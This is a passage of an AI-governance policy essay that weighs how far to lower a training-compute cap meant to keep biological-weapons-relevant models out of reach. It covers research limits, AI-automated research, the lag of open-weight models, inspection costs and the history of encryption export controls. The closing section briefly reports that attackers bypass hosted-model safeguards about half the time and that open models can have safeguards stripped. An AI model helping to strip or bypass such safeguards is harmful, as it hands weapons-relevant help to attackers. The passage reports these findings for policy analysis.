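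Governments could start with much milder measures. Scher and colleagues suggest first restricting the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want legal, paid work and would avoid a field that had become disreputable. In 2014 the United States stopped federal funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, without banning the experiments. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists working on recombinant DNA agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments.

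Companies produced 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations and published them, so anyone training a small model could use them. If companies withheld the details of their best training recipes and datasets, the required compute would fall more slowly for everybody else. Many companies already have commercial reasons to withhold these details, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This makes work harder for universities and small companies, which depend on published research, and for outside researchers who look for flaws in it.

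Secrecy also makes the regulator's job harder. A company's secret method still lowers the compute that company needs to cross the capability line, and a thief or departing employee can take the method elsewhere. So the regulator has to know about unpublished methods. The MIRI draft would protect trade secrets by logging who sees a developer's data and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away. But it also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An American company would in effect be showing its most efficient methods to the Chinese government. For a weapons cap, it would be better to let inspectors confirm that a run used approved methods without passing on the code.

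Governments could also limit distillation by requiring developers of closed models above the capability line to hide the models' intermediate reasoning, cap how much text one customer can collect, and look for groups of accounts that gather outputs in bulk. The measured benefit looks small, because Ho and colleagues' estimate of the catch-up rate changed little when they left out distilled models. These limits are still worth having because they burden few people, but they do nothing about open-weight models, whose outputs anyone can generate privately.

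Whatever measures a government chooses, the regulator should keep lowering the cap at the old rate until measurements show that the fall has slowed, because passing a ban does not show that r has decreased.

### Objections to restricting research

The obvious drawback is lost science. Cheaper training also helps people who build translation tools or models for hospitals, and a method for training general-purpose models usually helps with all of these. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that the restrictions can be narrow and have negligible effects outside AI, but accept that the rules may have to be somewhat broad within it. That seems too optimistic for a weapons cap, where the rules would have to cover datasets, small models and some biology.

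Restrictions on research can also conflict with free speech, especially in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule is constitutional. Scher notes that a 1990s court challenge to the government's controls on publishing encryption code also ended without a binding precedent. The legality of a research ban is therefore unsettled, but restrictions on government funding would probably face fewer legal problems.

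Interviews and employment checks intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and a government could abuse them. Scher and colleagues admit this, but they argue the alternative carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument does not apply to a weapons cap. Someone who accepts the cap only to prevent biological attacks must weigh the intrusion against the number of attacks it would prevent, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

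The effect of weak enforcement is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects and think that legal restrictions would seriously hamper the rest. Even a poorly enforced ban can slow the catch-up rate, because fewer people would do and share research. But methods are easy to copy. If one group defied the ban and published an advance as large as the transformer, everyone could use it within days, and the cap would have to fall about 7-fold at once.

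### When AI systems do the research

Most of these measures are designed for research done by people. AI systems now do part of it, which could make the required compute fall faster. If research ran s times as fast, an r-fold yearly fall would become an rˢ-fold one. A 30% speed-up would turn a 10-fold fall into a 20-fold one, and a doubling would turn it into a 100-fold one. At the 100-fold rate, the required compute would drop from 10²⁵ FLOP to what one H100 can perform in a year in about fifteen months.

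*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that this could happen. It measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent always ran it. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts who used the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

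The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the human standard to reach a comparable score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human. This compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

If the trend carried over to real AI research, it would undo whatever slowing effect a cap has. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain each year, much faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute per innovation that Barnett found. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better research judgement alone would set off ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

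There are good reasons to doubt that the trend carries over. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the final scores when they ignored compute. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The tasks also give quick, reliable scores, which real research seldom does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' advantage in compute fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. But the lack of new ideas should not reassure a regulator too much, because much of the fall in required compute has come from better data and careful tuning, which models are good at.

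A harder test gave a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to discover a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Company reports are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress.

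On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The interview included no measurements, so the October report deserves more weight, although the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two.

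OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises the company's November figures, in which the agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

For now, AI has probably not raised the catch-up rate by much. If the compute needed to match a given capability truly falls 10-fold a year, lowering the cap 20-fold a year by default would keep pace with a speed-up of up to 30%. A regulator should look for larger changes among small training runs first, since experiments on those take an AI system the least compute. One TasteVal attempt uses about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require a declaration.

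Using AI models as researchers would also make it less effective to monitor people. Inspectors would learn little from interviews, employment records and whistleblowers about a project that consists of a few people and many copies of a model. Scher points out that they would instead have to find out whether anyone was running models to do AI research, which is much harder than finding a large training run. The MIRI draft assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models were not good enough at research for this to matter.

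Many AI companies already scan conversations with the models on their own servers for signs of weapons work. They could look for restricted AI research in the same way, though it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary programming. Nobody can monitor open-weight models that people run on their own chips, and the best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

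## Deciding when to stop lowering the cap

At best, lowering the cap or banning research will probably only delay access to weapons-relevant models, and each further month of delay imposes a greater burden as the cap falls. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell when the burden of another cut would outweigh its benefit.

### What a further cut is worth

If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, lowering the cap by a factor of k gains a delay of

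Δt = log k / log r

Halving the cap adds about three and a half months of delay at r = 10 and seven and a half at r = 3. A tenfold cut adds twelve months at r = 10 and about twenty-five at r = 3. The delay doesn't depend on the starting level, but the burden on developers is much greater when the cap is already low, because far more people train small models than large ones.

Suppose developers worldwide want to train 100 models a year with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and that this number grows tenfold each time the FLOP level falls tenfold. Suppose also that the monitored threshold stays at a hundredth of the cap and that inspecting a declared run costs $1,000.

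| Cap (FLOP) | Runs forbidden each year | Runs to inspect each year | Yearly cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 9,900 | $10 million |
| 10²³ | 1,000 | 99,000 | $99 million |
| 10²² | 10,000 | 990,000 | $990 million |

At r = 10, each step down the table gains one more year and makes inspections cost ten times as much. The regulator must also count the work that the cap forbids. On these assumptions, developers would have spent about $230 million a year on the runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP alone, and presumably expected to gain more than that.

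Another year of cuts is worthwhile if

q × H > I + L

H is the extra harm expected per year if anyone could train a weapons-relevant model, and q is the share of that harm the cap prevents. I is the yearly cost of inspections, and L is the yearly loss from work the cap forbids.

H is the hardest of these to estimate. The forecasters linked a fivefold laboratory uplift to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, H is about equal to the harm already expected from such outbreaks. If, for example, there is already a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, H is $1 billion. If the cap prevents half the harm, a year of protection is worth $500 million, which would pay for the inspections at a cap of 10²³ FLOP but not at 10²².

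A real regulator would have to replace all these figures. But inspection costs grow tenfold with each tenfold cut in the cap, so a tenfold error in H moves the stopping point by only about one such cut, or one year at r = 10.

The value of a delay also depends on whether people use it to prepare. If nobody does, a month of delay prevents one month of the extra attacks. If governments build defences in that month, H is lower in every later year, so early months are usually worth more than late ones.

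Developers outside the agreement limit how much delay any cut to the cap can gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for superintelligence, and the delay could be shorter for weapons uplift because it requires less compute, which more developers can obtain.

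### Models that nobody can recall

Some arms treaties reduce existing stocks of weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A cap on training cannot remove AI models whose parameters are already public. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had been published. The draft treaty lets people keep using them.

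In the first five months of 2026, the best published models also trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average on Epoch AI's general index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, published in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, had roughly the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

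Some of these figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

The evidence is thinner for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to put in a formula, and it covers cybersecurity as well as biology. Somebody could get a better figure by comparing the open and closed models on the Bio Capabilities Index, which is built in the same way as Epoch AI's general index. It is on SecureBio's public dashboard, which scores models from nine companies.

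OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025. Even if published models lag ten months behind, they would have reached about the same general level by the middle of 2026. OpenAI's rating was a precaution, so this does not prove that a published model can coach a novice. But before cutting the cap further, a regulator should remove the safeguards from the strongest published models and test them against the capability line.

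If one of them passes, q is close to zero for that line, because an attacker can download the model instead of training one. Further cuts would then burden lawful developers with almost no benefit. The regulator could instead raise the capability line from helping novices to replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic judges that none of its models up to Mythos 5.2 can replace such specialists. The cap would rise to match the new line, then start falling again.

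A law could also forbid developers to publish closed models that already have weapons-relevant capabilities. Enforcing it would take very little work compared with inspecting thousands of small training runs, and it would keep the same capabilities from spreading.

### The case that compute limits are the wrong tool

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who has called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. She thinks people who set thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. A cap that must fall tenfold a year to keep blocking the same capability seems to support her view.

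Lowering the cap also removes an advantage that first made compute attractive as a basis for regulation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a threshold can single out the most advanced models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training those models costs millions of dollars. A cap of 10²² FLOP burdens all three groups. Like Heim and Koessler, the article recommends using a threshold only as a first filter.

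These are good reasons not to push a cap down to the level of a gaming computer. They are much weaker at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the cap would affect perhaps a hundred training runs a year. So they mostly bear on when to stop lowering the cap.

A newer objection would apply to a cap at any level. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses cyberattacks, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent preparation. Uren reads the call as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people, and agrees with them because published models have nearly caught up. If the same were true of biology, no cap on training would help. A regulator can find out in weeks by running the test of published models.

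### The case for using the delay to build defences

Pilz and colleagues want the biggest developers, who will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, to warn governments during the critical period so that governments can prepare. On this view, the cap needs to last only until governments have prepared.

The lag between closed and published models, four to ten months, is too short to develop a vaccine even at the record pace. The COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals. Three tenfold cuts to the cap at r = 10 would add three years, provided that no published model has crossed the line.

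Pilz and colleagues describe several ways the plan could fail. Developers may not notice a dangerous ability until the public has the model. Companies may not build defences without being paid, so governments may have to commission them. Defending with AI also requires a better model than the attacker's, and the defender's lead is small when the attacker is a state or a large company. A cap shrinks that lead further by holding back the best lawful models.

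That matters less in biology than in cybersecurity, because many biological defences are not AI models. Vaccines, air filters, protective equipment and checks on DNA orders can all improve under a cap. But governments would have to pay for them, and a cap alone gives nobody a reason to do so.

### The case for stopping the fall altogether

Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim but doubt it will be enough. They expect some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, to be cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have a head start.

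In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can already be too slow even after they have repaired a fault. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a published model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

If biology is like this, there is no safe time to stop lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt the research that makes training cheaper, and lift restrictions only after certain conditions are met, including strong controls on misuse. They also think governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control running models as well as training them. It may be too late to do this for the novice line, which Anthropic already treats several of its models as having crossed, but there may still be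 time for the expert line.

The dispute depends largely on whether physical obstacles still stop an attacker who has all the necessary advice. If novices with better advice would still fail about as often as those in the 2025 laboratory trial, then screening and other physical controls can add to those obstacles, and a few years' delay is worth having. If a new trial showed that novices succeed much more often with 2026 models, the argument for no longer lowering the cap would be much stronger.

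### How export controls on encryption gave way

Governments have tried to hold back cryptography as it kept getting easier to run. During the Second World War the US Navy paid about $50,000 (about $1 million in today's money) for each of its Bombes, machines for breaking German ciphers. Into the 1970s, serious encryption required special equipment or a mainframe, and American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence.

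Academics later rediscovered methods that intelligence agencies had kept secret. In 1977, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages. Ordinary computers could not run it comfortably until about 1990. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

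The export rules also set a limit that went out of date. In the early 1990s companies could readily export encryption software with keys of up to 40 bits, a length that allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student with some 250 computers found such a key in three and a half hours. The government had just begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys on certain conditions. In July 1998 a civil-liberties group found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

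This history supports the critics of compute limits on one point, that export rules do not keep software in the country once somebody has published it and ordinary computers can run it. Published AI models are in the same position today. The delay lasted more than twenty years after RSA, but slow computers probably caused more of it than the law did.

The comparison with encryption rules is weaker for training. Those rules never limited computers, and Americans could still use strong encryption domestically. A compute cap would also apply within a country, and inspectors would start with specialised chips that few companies make. A skilled programmer can write an encryption program alone, whereas training a capable model still takes a lot of hardware. That difference disappears as the required compute falls towards a few chips, and detection fails at that point too.

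Banks and online shops needed encryption, so companies pressed the government to relax its controls, and the spread of encryption made most people safer. Hardly anybody would lobby for the right to make pathogens, but companies would lobby for general-purpose models, and a model good enough to coach a novice in biology also has many legitimate uses. The commercial pressure would therefore be similar, but the harm from yielding to it could be far greater.

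The old export limits on encryption also did harm after they had stopped being useful. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption of that era, because the software still supported it. A regulator who stops enforcing a compute cap should repeal or raise it, so that honest developers are not the only people still obeying it.

### Signs that the cap has stopped working

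- A published model reaches the capability line when testers remove its safeguards.
- Novices in a laboratory trial do several times better with a lawful or published model than without one.
- Newly published models keep scoring higher on a fixed set of biology tests, although the cap has been falling at the measured rate.
- A capable model appears that no declared training run can explain.
- The required compute drops below what 16 H100s can do in a few months, a level at which inspectors would struggle to find the chips.
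- Legislators exempt one industry after another because the cap blocks ordinary work.

A published model over the line is enough reason to stop lowering the cap for that line. Rising scores are more ambiguous because the cap may have fallen too slowly, so the regulator could try one steep cut before giving up. The hardware sign may already be present, since in about five months 16 H100s could supply the low-end estimate of the compute needed to reach the novice line.

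### Measures that could take over

- Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping.
- Governments can control the sale of some laboratory equipment.
- Developers who run models on their own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts that keep making them.
- Developers can reserve the most sensitive biological abilities for researchers whose identity they have checked.
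- Cloud companies can verify their customers and shut down models that are causing harm.
- Health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks and keep vaccines and protective equipment ready.

Safeguards on hosted models are the easiest of these to start, because the largest developers already have them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to 542 questions written by experts. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, and nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a cautious model can still be useful to biologists.

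No published model refused even half of the dangerous questions, and CAISI points out that people who run a published model themselves can get around whatever safeguards it has. Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. In tests summarised by Bengio in *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Safeguards on hosted models therefore protect a capability only until a published model has it too, which at present takes between four and ten months.

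DNA screening works no matter where the customer got the advice, so it remains useful even after someone publishes a model with weapons-relevant capabilities. Governments should put it first and make it compulsory while the cap is still effective, because passing a new screening law could easily take longer than the extra time gained by cutting the cap tenfold.
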